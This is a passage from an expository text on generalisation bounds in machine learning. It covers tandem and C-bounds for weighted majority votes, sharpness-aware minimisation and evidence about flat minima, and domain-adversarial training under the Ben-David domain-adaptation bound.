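In the example, any two different classifiers have a tandem loss of zero, and each classifier's tandem loss with itself is its own error. With equal weights, each of the nine pairs has a probability of one ninth, so the average tandem loss is (0.30 + 0.35 + 0.35)/9 = 0.111 and the bound is 0.444. The best classifier alone has a tandem loss of 0.30 and a bound of 1.2, which is vacuous. The weights that minimise the tandem bound are about 0.37, 0.32 and 0.32, and a vote with those weights still makes no mistakes.

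The tandem bound can be looser than the first-order bound. If all the members make the same predictions, it is twice as large. With two classes, the average tandem loss equals the average error minus half the rate at which two randomly drawn members disagree, so the tandem bound is lower only if the disagreement rate is higher than the average error.

To calculate the bound from data, Masegosa and colleagues use

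4 × ( t / (1 − λ/2) + [ 2 KL(ρ‖π) + ln(2√n/δ) ] / ( λ(1 − λ/2) n ) ),

where t is the average tandem loss on n examples, ρ and π are the voting weights and the prior, and λ is a number between 0 and 2 that one can adjust along with the weights. The KL divergence counts twice because each pair has two members. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the exact PAC-Bayes theorem gives a tighter bound, but that this one is more convenient to minimise.

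### Weighting the trees in a random forest

A random forest normally gives its decision trees equal weights. It trains each tree on a random sample of the training data, drawn with replacement, which leaves out more than a third of the examples. The omitted examples can serve as test data for that tree, so the bounds need no separate held-out set. For the tandem loss of two trees, the test data are the examples missing from both samples, about 13% of the total.

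Masegosa and colleagues trained forests of 100 trees on 17 data sets with about 3,000 to 70,000 examples each. They set aside 20% of the data for testing and repeated each experiment 50 times. The table shows some of the average errors, in per cent.

| Data set | Average single tree | Vote, equal weights | Vote, first-order weights | Vote, tandem weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18.7 | 3.1 | 16.0 | 3.2 |
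| Letter | 18.6 | 3.6 | 15.0 | 3.8 |
| Splice | 17.6 | 3.0 | 11.3 | 3.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 23.5 | 11.8 | 20.7 | 11.9 |
| Protein | 53.9 | 33.0 | 49.4 | 33.4 |
| Cod-RNA | 8.5 | 4.0 | 7.2 | 4.0 |
| Adult | 20.9 | 16.9 | 19.1 | 17.0 |

Minimising the first-order bound raised the test error on 16 of the 17 data sets, all but a mushroom data set on which every vote was perfect. On MNIST the error was five times as high as with equal weights, and not much lower than a single tree's. In the two cases where the paper plots the weights, a few top trees had nearly all the weight.

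This happens because, for a fixed λ, the first-order bound is lowest when each tree's weight is proportional to e^(−λn × its error). On Fashion-MNIST, every tree had at least 20,000 unseen examples. With the λ that suits this sample size, a tree whose error is one percentage point higher than another's gets less than a hundred-thousandth of the other's weight.

Minimising the tandem bound spread the weight over many trees. This avoided the damage but was rarely a real improvement on equal weights. The test error rose on 11 data sets and fell on five, but never changed by more than 0.44 percentage points.

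The tandem bound was the better objective but usually the looser bound. With equal weights, the first-order bound was lower on 11 data sets, including Adult, where it was 45% and the tandem bound was 58%. On the protein data, both were vacuous. The tandem bound is at a disadvantage because it has fewer examples for each pair of trees and counts the KL divergence twice.

Lorenzen, Igel and Seldin had earlier found a milder form of the same problem in *On PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Random Forests* (2018), where they minimised the first-order bound on seven data sets. The test error rose on four of them (from 15.2% to 17.0% on Adult, for example), stayed the same on two and fell on one. Their trees could use every feature at every split, whereas those of Masegosa and colleagues were limited to a small random subset. This probably made the trees more alike, so concentrating the weight on a few of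 them did less harm.

### The C-bound

An older bound, the C-bound, uses both the average error m and the average tandem loss t. It follows from the Chebyshev–Cantelli inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far above its mean, given its variance. If m is below one half,

error of the vote ≤ (t − m²) / (t − m + ¼).

The numerator is the variance of W. In the three-classifier example with equal weights, W is the same on every input, so the variance is zero and the C-bound is exact:

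| Weights | True error | First-order bound | Tandem bound | C-bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0 |
| All on the best classifier | 0.30 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.84 |

Masegosa and colleagues prove that the C-bound is never higher than the tandem bound when m and t are known exactly. If classifiers each have an error of 20% and err independently, the first-order bound is 40%. As the number of classifiers grows, the tandem bound approaches 16%, while the C-bound and the vote's true error approach zero.

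In practice, one has to estimate m and t, and the C-bound is very sensitive to them because its denominator can be small. With equal weights in the example, the denominator is 0.028, so raising t by 0.01 to allow for uncertainty increases the C-bound from zero to 0.26, but the tandem bound only from 0.44 to 0.48. The forests on the letter data had a tandem bound of 47% and a C-bound, calculated from the same two quantities, of 84%.

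The fraction also makes the C-bound hard to minimise. *Risk Bounds for the Majority Vote* (2015) presents an algorithm, MinCq, that reduces the task to a simple quadratic program. But it works only with two classes, and every voter must be paired with one that always gives the opposite answer. Weight can move within a pair, but not from one pair to another. When Lorenzen and colleagues tried this approach on random forests, almost all the weight stayed on the original trees, in nearly equal shares. The test error was the same as with equal weights on six of the seven data sets and slightly higher on the other.

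Two groups published more flexible methods in 2021. Viallard, Germain and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Bounding Majority Vote Learning Algorithms*, used gradient descent to minimise full PAC-Bayes versions of the C-bound, and obtained accurate votes with non-vacuous guarantees. Wu and colleagues removed the uncertain quantities from the denominator. For any number μ below one half, they show that

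error of the vote ≤ (t − 2μm + μ²) / (½ − μ)².

Setting μ to zero gives the tandem bound, and the best μ gives the C-bound. The only variable in the denominator is now μ, which the user chooses, so errors in estimating m and t have a more predictable effect. The formula is also easier to minimise.

### Ensembles of neural networks

*On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (Hauptvogel and Igel, 2024) applied the same bounds to neural networks. In its plotted examples, minimising the first-order bound put all the weight on a single network, while minimising the tandem bound did not. When the networks came from separate training runs, the weights from the tandem bound gave about the same accuracy as equal weights.

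Tandem weights were more useful when some networks were worse than others. Hauptvogel and Igel added networks saved at earlier stages of each training run to an ensemble for CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. With equal weights, this raised the test error from 20.6% to 22.0%, but with tandem weights the error was 20.7%, because the procedure gave little weight to the poor networks. It also tightened the bounds. For one ensemble on CIFAR-10, the bound fell from 57.5% to 25.7%, although the test error was only about 6%. The procedure needed extra held-out data because these networks, unlike the trees in a forest, had trained on the whole training set.

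Hauptvogel and Igel also discuss work by Luis Ortega and colleagues, who used a related bound to train the networks themselves, not just to weight them. With larger networks, the resulting ensembles were no better than ensembles of separately trained networks, and sometimes worse. The bound was also no longer valid, because the networks depended on the data used to calculate it.

### When minimising the tandem bound also hurt

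Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *On the disintegration of the stochastic majority vote*, compared several bounds as training objectives on 15 data sets. The voters were decision stumps for two-class problems and random forest trees for the rest. Tandem weights had a lower test error than first-order weights on ten data sets, the same error on three and a higher error on two.

One of the ties was on the mushroom data, where both methods had an error of 4.6%, probably because both gave more than half the weight to the same stump, which then decided every vote. Weighting the vote by a third bound, based on the chance that at least half of 100 randomly drawn voters are wrong, gave an error of 1.1%.

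The worst result was on the protein data, where the error was 63.5% with tandem weights and 54.4% with first-order weights. Always predicting the most common of the three classes would give an error of about 54%. Both bounds were vacuous, at 139% and 113%.

The tandem bound can be lower for a worse vote because it depends on how much of the weight is on members that are wrong, even when this does not change the outcome. An input adds 4 to the total before averaging if every member gets it wrong and 2.56 if members with 80% of the weight do, a difference of 1.44, but the vote is usually wrong either way. Raising the wrong share on another input from 45% to 55% adds only 0.40, although with two classes it turns a correct vote into a mistake. Trade-offs like this are more likely when the members are often wrong, as they were on the protein data.

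Bastian and colleagues avoid this problem by bounding the error of the vote directly. They build on a 2021 method by Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues that learns a distribution over sets of voting weights, so that each draw gives a complete vote. Their bound applies to a single vote drawn from this distribution. On MNIST the bound was 16.0%, compared with 44.8% for the tandem bound, but the test error was slightly higher than with the tandem bound, at 14.8% compared with 14.3%.

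On Adult, where the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, the direct method cut the bound from 53% to 27% but raised the test error from 17.0% to 24.1%. That error was the same in all ten runs and matches the share of the rarer class, so the vote apparently gave everyone the same answer. The method of Zantedeschi and colleagues, which averages over all votes exactly, reached a bound of 24.8% and a test error of 22.3%, both lower than the direct method's. This suggests that the optimiser stopped well short of the best vote, and that the direct bound itself may not have caused the rise in error.

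## Minimising sharpness

A trained network is sharp if small changes to its weights raise the training loss a lot, and flat if they barely affect it. PAC-Bayes bounds favour flat networks because they can tolerate more noise in their weights. In 2020, researchers at Google turned one of these bounds into a training method called sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which made many image classifiers more accurate. But in later experiments, lowering sharpness often did not reduce the error, and nobody has fully explained why SAM works.

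### From an observation to an objective

In the 1990s, Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber argued that flat networks should generalise better, because one can write down their weights with fewer digits. Interest grew when *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) used the idea to explain why networks trained with larger batches often did worse on new data. SGD estimates the gradient at each step from a batch of training examples, and larger batches let more processors share the work.

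Keskar and colleagues trained six networks with Adam, a popular variant of SGD, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set. They measured sharpness as roughly the largest percentage rise in the loss within a small box around the trained weights. The table shows three of the networks, with accuracy in per cent.

| Network | Test accuracy, small batches | Test accuracy, large batches | Sharpness, small batches | Sharpness, large batches |
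|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.0 | 97.8 | 1.2 | 205 |
| CIFAR-10, deep convolutional | 89.2 | 87.3 | 8.7 | 925 |
| CIFAR-100, deep convolutional | 63.1 | 57.8 | 12.8 | 422 |

These networks fitted the training data almost equally well with small or large batches, but large batches made them 33 to 167 times as sharp. Keskar and colleagues suggested that the noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of narrow valleys in the loss. But sharpness did not rise in proportion to the change in accuracy. It rose most on MNIST, where accuracy hardly changed.

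There were other early signs that sharpness and generalisation were only loosely linked. Keskar and colleagues tried data augmentation and two other remedies, which recovered some of the accuracy lost with large batches but left the networks relatively sharp. *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning* (2017) measured sharpness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. Larger batches raised this eigenvalue, but networks trained with regularisers tended to have larger eigenvalues and still generalised better. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), later work traced the large-batch problem to too few weight updates and removed it by adjusting their number.

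Even so, measures of sharpness did best when Jiang and colleagues ranked thousands of networks, and this encouraged researchers to minimise sharpness directly.

### The bound behind SAM

Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, start from a theorem about a network with k weights, collected in a vector w. Leaving out a factor close to 1, it gives with probability at least 1 − δ

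R(w) ≤ max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of r(w + ε) + √( [ k ln(1 + ‖w‖²/ρ²) + 4 ln(n/δ) + smaller terms ] / (n − 1) ).

Here ε is a change to the weights and ρ is the greatest length it may have. The first term is therefore the worst training loss near w, which equals the training loss at w plus the sharpness. The proof has four steps:

1. Take a posterior that adds a little Gaussian noise to every trained weight, and a prior centred on zero. A PAC-Bayes theorem then bounds the average risk of the noisy networks.
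2. Choose the width of the prior from a list fixed in advance. This leads to the square-root term, which grows with the length of the weight vector.
3. Set the noise so that its total length is almost always below ρ. The average training loss of the noisy networks is then at most the worst loss within ρ, apart from a small correction.
4. Assume that adding noise does not lower the risk. The bound then also covers the network without noise.

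Foret and colleagues expect the assumption in step 4 to hold for the final weights but not for every w, so the theorem is weaker than a bound that covers any network the optimiser might reach. The theorem's bound is also extremely loose. With 10 million weights, 50,000 examples and ρ = 0.05, the square-root term is about 35, or 3,500%, even for a weight vector of norm 1.

### What SAM keeps from the theorem

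SAM keeps the first term and replaces the second with ordinary weight decay. For each batch, it updates the weights in two steps:

1. Calculate the gradient g at the current weights w, and move a distance ρ uphill to w′ = w + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Calculate the gradient g′ at w′, then go back to w and move downhill along g′, so the new weights are w − ηg′, where η is the learning rate.

The uphill step finds a nearby point with a high loss, and the downhill step changes the weights in the direction that would reduce the loss at that point. The table compares this procedure with the theorem.

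| Theorem | SAM |
|---|---|
| Square-root term | Weight decay with a tuned strength |
| ρ fixed in advance | ρ tuned on held-out data |
| Worst change within ρ | A single uphill step |
| Exact gradient of the worst loss | Gradient without the second-derivative terms |
| One worst change for the whole training set | A separate change for each batch or part of a batch |
| Loss no higher than 1 | Cross-entropy, which has no upper limit |

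The resulting objective is a regulariser inspired by a bound, and its value gives no guarantee. Some of the departures from the bound improved results. In an initial experiment, restoring the second-derivative terms gave a higher test error. Calculating separate changes to the weights for smaller groups of examples tended to lower the error, and sharpness measured this way also predicted the generalisation gap better.

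Foret and colleagues also tried replacing the uphill step with random noise of the same length. Training with random noise is closer to minimising the original PAC-Bayes bound, which is tighter because it uses the average loss instead of the worst one. But it produced a less accurate network, so the looser quantity was the better objective, as it had been for Chung and colleagues' support vector machines.

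### The accuracy gains

Each SAM update needs two gradients, so on CIFAR Foret and colleagues allowed ordinary training twice as many passes through the data and reported its better result. The table shows some of the test errors in per cent. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Data set and network | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.2 | 1.6 |
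| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 16.1 | 12.8 |
| CIFAR-100, PyramidNet with ShakeDrop | 10.6 | 10.3 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50, 100 passes | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152, 400 passes | 20.9 | 18.4 |

The ordinary ResNet-152 had a slightly lower error rate with 200 passes, at 20.3%, but SAM's was still almost two points lower. SAM's gains were much larger when some training labels were wrong. When Foret and colleagues randomly changed 40% of the CIFAR-10 training labels, accuracy on clean test images was 68.8% with SGD and 93.4% with SAM.

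SAM also reduced sharpness, lowering the top Hessian eigenvalue of one WideResNet from about 24 to 1. Error therefore fell along with sharpness, which is consistent with flatness improving generalisation, but also with SAM helping in some other way.

### An equivalent network can be arbitrarily sharp

Three years before SAM, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that a network's sharpness depends on its parameterisation. Rescaling the layers of a ReLU network can change its sharpness without changing any of its predictions.

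The one-unit network v × max(0, wx) makes this easy to calculate. Suppose its only training example has x = 1 and a target of 1. With a squared loss, every positive w and v with vw = 1 fits perfectly, and the top Hessian eigenvalue is

2(w² + v²).

The eigenvalue is 4 when both weights are 1, but about 200 when w = 10 and v = 0.1. Dinh and colleagues prove that rescaling can make it arbitrarily large at any minimum with a nonzero Hessian in a ReLU network with one hidden layer. They also examine a definition of flatness based on the volume of the surrounding low-loss region. Because the weights can be rescaled without limit, this volume is infinite around every minimum with nonzero layers, so all of these minima are equally flat under that definition.

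The result proves that a sharp network can generalise well, but not that a flat one can generalise badly, which is the greater concern when minimising sharpness. One could also object that ordinary training would never produce such lopsided weights.

*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) removed the dependence on scale by measuring each weight's change relative to the weight's size. With w = 10 and v = 0.1, a 1% change is 0.1 for w and 0.001 for v, and either changes the output by 1%. Kwon and colleagues prove that this adaptive sharpness stays the same under any rescaling that leaves the loss unchanged. Across networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout, adaptive sharpness had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the generalisation gap, compared with 0.17 for ordinary sharpness.

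Kwon and colleagues also turned adaptive sharpness into a training method, which improved accuracy in image classification and translation. One version limits the total length of the relative weight changes, and another limits the largest of them. The second predicted generalisation better, with an average correlation of 0.63 against 0.43 when only one setting varied at a time, but they found the first more suitable for training.

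### Lowering the top eigenvalue by different means

If flatness itself reduces the error, other ways of making a network flatter should help too. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022) tested this in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*. They used settings common in practice, which also answers the objection that Dinh and colleagues' networks were artificial. Most of their experiments trained VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 until it classified 99% of the training images correctly. Small batches had 100 images and large ones 5,000. The dropout experiments used a simpler network on Fashion-MNIST.

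| Change to training | Top eigenvalue | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Higher learning rate, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Higher learning rate, large batches | Falls | Stops rising |
| Batch size and learning rate raised in proportion | Falls | Stays about the same |
| Stronger SAM, small batches | Falls | Rises |
| Stronger SAM, large batches | Falls | Falls slightly |
| Dropout raised to 20% | Falls | Rises slightly |
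| Dropout raised much further | Falls | Falls |
| Batch normalisation added | Stays about the same | Rises at high learning rates, falls at low ones |

The learning rate η reliably affects sharpness because large-batch gradient descent becomes unstable where the top eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2/η, and so moves away from those regions. The eigenvalue settles near 400 with a learning rate of 0.005, and near 40 with 0.05.

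These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation across finished networks, because the researchers changed the sharpness and measured the effect on accuracy. They do not rule out a benefit from flatness, since each change also affects other properties of the network, and heavy dropout may do harm that outweighs the benefit. SAM's failure with large batches also depended on the architecture. With batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training, SAM improved accuracy for both batch sizes, although Kaur and colleagues ran that test only once per setting. Their conclusions cover only the top eigenvalue, not other measures of flatness.

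Selecting by this eigenvalue can also give a worse model from a single training run. *The effects of Hessian eigenvalue spectral density type* (2025) compared the eigenvalue with a new criterion for choosing among versions of a small ResNet saved during training. The version with the lowest eigenvalue was 55.4% accurate, while the new criterion picked a much earlier version that was 56.9% accurate.

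### When flatter models did worse

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) tested adaptive sharpness, which corrects for scale, on larger and newer models, mostly transformers. It found no support for a correlation with test error, or for a weaker pattern in which the flattest models do well but some sharp ones do too. Dependence on scale may therefore not be the only reason ordinary sharpness fails.

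They first tested 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, with test errors from 22% to 37%. One version of the sharpness measure was unrelated to test error, and another was higher for the better models. They then tested 50 copies of the language model BERT that differed only in the random seed used for fine-tuning. The copies' errors ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of unusual sentences, but no correlation between error and sharpness in these tests exceeded 0.04.

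Andriushchenko and colleagues found the clearest reversal in 72 versions of CLIP, a model trained on a very large collection of captioned images. All but one had been trained further on ImageNet, with different settings. The flatter models consistently did worse on sketches, artistic renditions and unusually difficult photographs.

The learning rate probably explains this. A high learning rate during fine-tuning leads to flatter models but also overwrites more of the features CLIP learned from its original, far larger data set. Those features had helped it with unfamiliar kinds of images. In networks trained from scratch, a high learning rate can instead improve generalisation. This is another case of causal Goodhart, because sharpness partly reflects the learning rate, which can help or harm generalisation.

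To check whether the size of the models or the data was the cause, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNets and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with training error of at most 1%. Sharpness predicted the error well among ResNets trained with the same data augmentation. When they pooled all the ResNets, the rank correlation fell to 0.30 for one version of the measure and −0.36 for another. For the transformers it was as low as −0.68.

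They use a very simple model to show why no single measure can work everywhere. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each weight βᵢ is the product of two trained numbers. With a suitable scaling, the average-case sharpness at a perfect fit is

|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β_d|,

while the worst-case sharpness is the largest |βᵢ|. If only a few inputs matter, a low sum is a good sign, because it favours solutions that ignore the rest. If all the inputs matter about equally, a low maximum is the better sign, because it favours spreading the weight evenly. Someone would have to know which kind of problem they had before choosing which sharpness to minimise.

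*A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) similarly proposes interpreting sharpness in terms of the complexity of the learned function, instead of assuming that flatter minima are always better.

### Flattest networks that memorise

In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) asked which networks have the lowest sharpness among those that fit the training data perfectly. They measured sharpness as the trace of the Hessian, the sum of its eigenvalues, and used a problem simple enough to analyse exactly. An input is a list of 30 numbers, each +1 or −1, and its label is the product of the first two. The networks have one hidden layer and are trained on 100 examples.

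The answer depends on small details of the hidden layer:

| Hidden layer | Do all the flattest networks generalise? | Did SAM generalise? |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | Yes | Yes |
| Simplified batch normalisation | Yes | Yes |
| Bias | No | No |
| Bias and simplified layer normalisation | No | Yes |

A bias is a constant that the network adds to a unit's input. Without one, a ReLU unit can be active for an input x or for −x, but not both, so each unit is active on about half of all inputs and cannot memorise an individual example. Wen and colleagues prove that the flattest networks of this type have small weights and generalise once there are somewhat more training examples than numbers in each input. For simplified batch normalisation, the proof needs a stricter condition on the training set, but SAM generalised even when the training set did not meet it. The most active hidden units in that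 network responded almost entirely to the first two numbers in the input, as they should.

With a bias, a unit can respond to one training example and to nothing else. A network with 100 such units can store all 100 labels and output zero for every other input. Its error is 1 − 100/2³⁰, or practically 100%. Yet no network that fits the data is flatter. For a perfect fit with a squared loss,

trace of the Hessian = (2/n) × sum over the examples of ‖∇f(xᵢ)‖²,

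where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. In this problem, the sum can never bring the trace below 4√31, or about 22.3. The memorising network reaches that value exactly, but so does a network with four active units that has learned the correct rule. Sharpness therefore cannot distinguish a perfect network from one that is wrong on every new input.

SAM found a much flatter network than gradient descent with weight decay did, but that network generalised far worse, and its test performance began to decline after 4,000 passes through the data. SAM computed its uphill step from one example at a time, a method that earlier theory had linked to a low trace. The same failure occurred when Wen and colleagues replaced ReLU with a smoother activation function. Minimising sharpness made generalisation worse in these experiments, although they used only a small network on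 an artificial task.

The last row of the table, for networks with simplified layer normalisation, is harder to explain. This normalisation divides the hidden units' values by their overall length for each input. Both memorising and correct networks can still be among the flattest, but with this normalisation SAM generalised almost perfectly. It did so even when the researchers fixed the size of the first layer's weights to stop SAM from lowering the trace just by enlarging those weights.

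Since both kinds of network are equally flat, low sharpness cannot explain why SAM found the correct one. Something else about SAM's training must have favoured it, perhaps the starting point or the path that training took, but Wen and colleagues could not identify it. SAM's success on photographs may also depend on a preference unrelated to sharpness, so its accuracy gains are weaker evidence that flatness helps than they first appeared.

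Wen and colleagues assumed that SAM reaches the flattest solution, which was approximately true in the experiments where they could check. *Flat Minima and Generalization* (2025) proves that SAM can minimise the training loss and still stop at a sharp solution, even when the loss is convex and has no separate valleys to get stuck in. A related method, sharpness-aware gradient descent, does reach a flat solution, but in some cases that solution has a strictly higher risk than the one found by ordinary gradient descent. SAM can also do worse than ordinary gradient descent. These are constructed worst cases, so they do not contradict the gains on real images.

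### A good regulariser and a good explanation

SAM can be useful even if sharpness does not explain generalisation. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, separate two questions that earlier work had often mixed:

- For a regulariser, does penalising the quantity during training produce a better model in a particular setting?
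- For an explanation, do models with less of the quantity consistently generalise better, across many trained models?

Weight decay works well as a regulariser, but the size of the weights can fail to explain generalisation because of rescaling. Cheng and colleagues would generally expect a quantity that explains generalisation well to be a promising regulariser, but not the reverse. Kwon and colleagues found an exception, where the better predictor of the generalisation gap was the less suitable training objective.

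The PAC-Bayes bound behind SAM depends on both sharpness and the size of the weights, so sharpness alone may only partly explain generalisation. Jiang and colleagues had tested measures that combined the two in a fixed formula, with modest results. Cheng and colleagues suspected the formula was at fault. They paired each of four sharpness measures with each of four complexity measures, and compared networks on both numbers without combining them.

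Their test applies only when one network is both flatter and less complex than another. It predicts that this network will have the smaller generalisation gap, measured as test loss minus training loss. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these predictions that are wrong, and random guessing would give about 50%.

Two of the sharpness measures use infinitely small changes to the weights, as the Hessian does. The other two use finite changes, up to noise with a standard deviation of half each weight's value. The table shows contradiction rates, in per cent, for the trace-based measures. Weight norm is the length of the weight vector, and function norm is the overall size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs.

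| Networks | Complexity measure | Tiny changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Weight norm | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalisation | Weight norm | 49.5 | 3.4 |
| VGG-13, no batch normalisation | Weight norm | 61.0 | 3.0 |
| ResNet-18, no batch normalisation | Function norm | 4.1 | 1.5 |
| Mixed architectures and optimisers | Weight norm | 64.6 | 27.0 |
| Mixed architectures and optimisers | Function norm | 11.5 | 6.6 |
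| WideResNet, no batch normalisation | Function norm | 27.7 | 31.3 |

The size of the change to the weights often mattered far more than whether the measure used the trace or the top eigenvalue. For ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, the weight-norm pair was no better than chance with tiny changes but reliable with large ones. This may help explain why Kaur and colleagues found the top eigenvalue so unreliable, since it describes only infinitely small changes.

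SAM is also harder to interpret because it acts much closer to the trained weights than the measures that explained generalisation best. If a weight vector has length 10, the large random changes used in those measures have a length of about 5, a hundred times SAM's usual ρ of 0.05. The two lengths are not directly comparable, because SAM searches for the worst direction instead of using a random one.

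Function norm gave the most stable results, especially for mixed collections of networks. This may be partly because of the use of loss instead of error rate. A network with larger outputs makes more confident predictions, so each mistake on new data adds more to its test loss, even if the number of mistakes is the same. The contradiction rate also leaves out every pair in which one network is flatter and the other less complex, which are the cases where someone training a network would have to trade flatness against lower complexity.

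No pair explained generalisation in the WideResNet without batch normalisation. All sixteen had contradiction rates of at least 27%, and the function-norm pair did no better on large changes. When the same architecture used batch normalisation, several pairs had rates of around 2%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measures of sharpness and complexity would close this gap or whether generalisation depends on a third factor.

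## Domain-invariant representations and the term that cannot be measured

The bounds in the earlier cases assume that new data come from the same distribution as the training data, which is often untrue. For example, a car maker might train a network on labelled, computer-generated road signs and then use it on photographs of real ones. In domain adaptation, which addresses this problem, the labelled training examples come from a source domain, and the model has to work in a target domain, for which there are only unlabelled examples.

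In papers from 2006 and 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues bounded the target risk in this setting by the sum of three terms, one of which requires target labels to calculate. Many methods minimise the other two by changing how a network represents its inputs, but this can increase the term that requires labels.

### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

Leaving out the terms for limited sample size, every model h in a class satisfies

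target risk of h ≤ source risk of h + d + λ.

The distance d measures how differently the class behaves in the two domains. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. The last term, λ, is the lowest total of source risk and target risk that any one model in the class achieves. (It is not the tuning weight that earlier sections called λ.) If a model has a source risk of 5%, d is 10% and λ is 2%, its target risk is at most 17%.

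The proof compares h with the model h* that achieves λ:

1. The target risk of h is at most the target risk of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree in the target domain.
2. That rate is at most d higher than their rate of disagreement in the source domain.
3. Two models can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their source disagreement is at most the sum of their source risks.

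Adding these up gives the source risk of h, plus d, plus the two risks of h*, which make up λ.

Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d, because it depends only on whether models' predictions match, not on whether they are correct. Estimating λ requires target labels. Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, note that researchers often treated λ as a constant and assumed it was tiny.

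### Domain-adversarial training

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training method, usually known as DANN. It aims for features that predict the label but do not reveal which domain an input came from. The network has three parts:

- The feature extractor turns each input into a list of numbers, its features.
- The label predictor uses the features to predict the label, and learns from source examples.
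- The domain classifier uses the same features to predict the domain, and learns from examples of both.

The feature extractor minimises

label loss on source examples − α × loss of the domain classifier,

while the domain classifier minimises its own loss. Ganin and colleagues implement this with a "gradient reversal layer" between the two. It passes the features forward unchanged, but flips the sign of the gradient on the way back. A change to the features that would have helped the domain classifier therefore becomes a change that hinders it. The weight α rises from 0 to 1 during training, because the domain classifier gives unreliable signals at first.

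The error rate ε of a domain classifier gives an estimate of the distance between the domains, 2(1 − 2ε), which is 2 if the classifier is always right and 0 if it can only guess.

DANN often worked well. The table shows target accuracy in per cent. MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs.

| Source and target | Source training only | DANN | Training on target labels |
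|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to MNIST-M | 52.3 | 76.7 | 96.0 |
| Synthetic numbers to SVHN | 86.7 | 91.1 | 92.2 |
| SVHN to MNIST | 54.9 | 73.9 | 99.4 |
| Synthetic to real road signs | 79.0 | 88.7 | 99.8 |

Domain-adversarial training also made it easier to match people across camera networks in all eight pairs of data sets that Ganin and colleagues tried. But it failed when adapting from MNIST to SVHN, where accuracy was about 25% with or without adaptation.

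### Why λ can grow

For a fixed class of models on the original inputs, λ is a constant, so leaving it out of the objective does not change which model is best. But DANN also learns the features, and the label predictor can use only what the features contain, so each choice of features allows a different, smaller set of models.

*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) shows that restricting the set of models can improve the measured term of the bound, d, while worsening the unmeasured term, λ. Removing models can only lower the distance d, because it is a maximum over pairs of models, and can only raise λ, because it is a minimum over models.

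DANN therefore minimises a regulariser taken from a bound, with one of the bound's terms left out. That term cannot be measured, whereas in boosting researchers could measure the neglected depth of the trees.

Requiring a low source risk rules out the crudest failure, in which the features are the same for every input. Such features make the domains indistinguishable, but they also make the source labels unpredictable. This leaves open whether features can have a low source risk and a distance of zero and still fail in the target domain.

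### A one-dimensional example

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) construct a simple case where this happens in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Source inputs are numbers spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 if they are above −1/2 and 0 otherwise. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 if they are below 3/2 and 0 otherwise. A rule that predicts 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, is right in both domains.

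Moving the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 makes both domains fill the interval from 0 to 1 evenly, so no classifier can tell them apart.

| Domain | Original input | Feature | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | −1 to −1/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 0 |
| Source | −1/2 to 0 | 1/2 to 1 | 1 |
| Target | 1 to 3/2 | 0 to 1/2 | 1 |
| Target | 3/2 to 2 | 1/2 to 1 | 0 |

The source input −0.25 and the target input 1.75 both become 0.75, but the first has label 1 and the second has label 0. Any prediction for the feature 0.75 is wrong in exactly one of the domains. The same is true of every other feature, so for every classifier

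source risk + target risk = 1.

A classifier with no source errors gets every target example wrong.

The domains can also be aligned correctly. Replacing each target input x with 2 − x flips the target interval and makes the labels match too. The next table compares the terms of the bound for the class of all rules that predict 1 inside some interval and 0 outside it.

| Features | Source risk | d | λ | Bound | Target risk |
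|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs, with the perfect rule | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Target moved down by 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Target flipped | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

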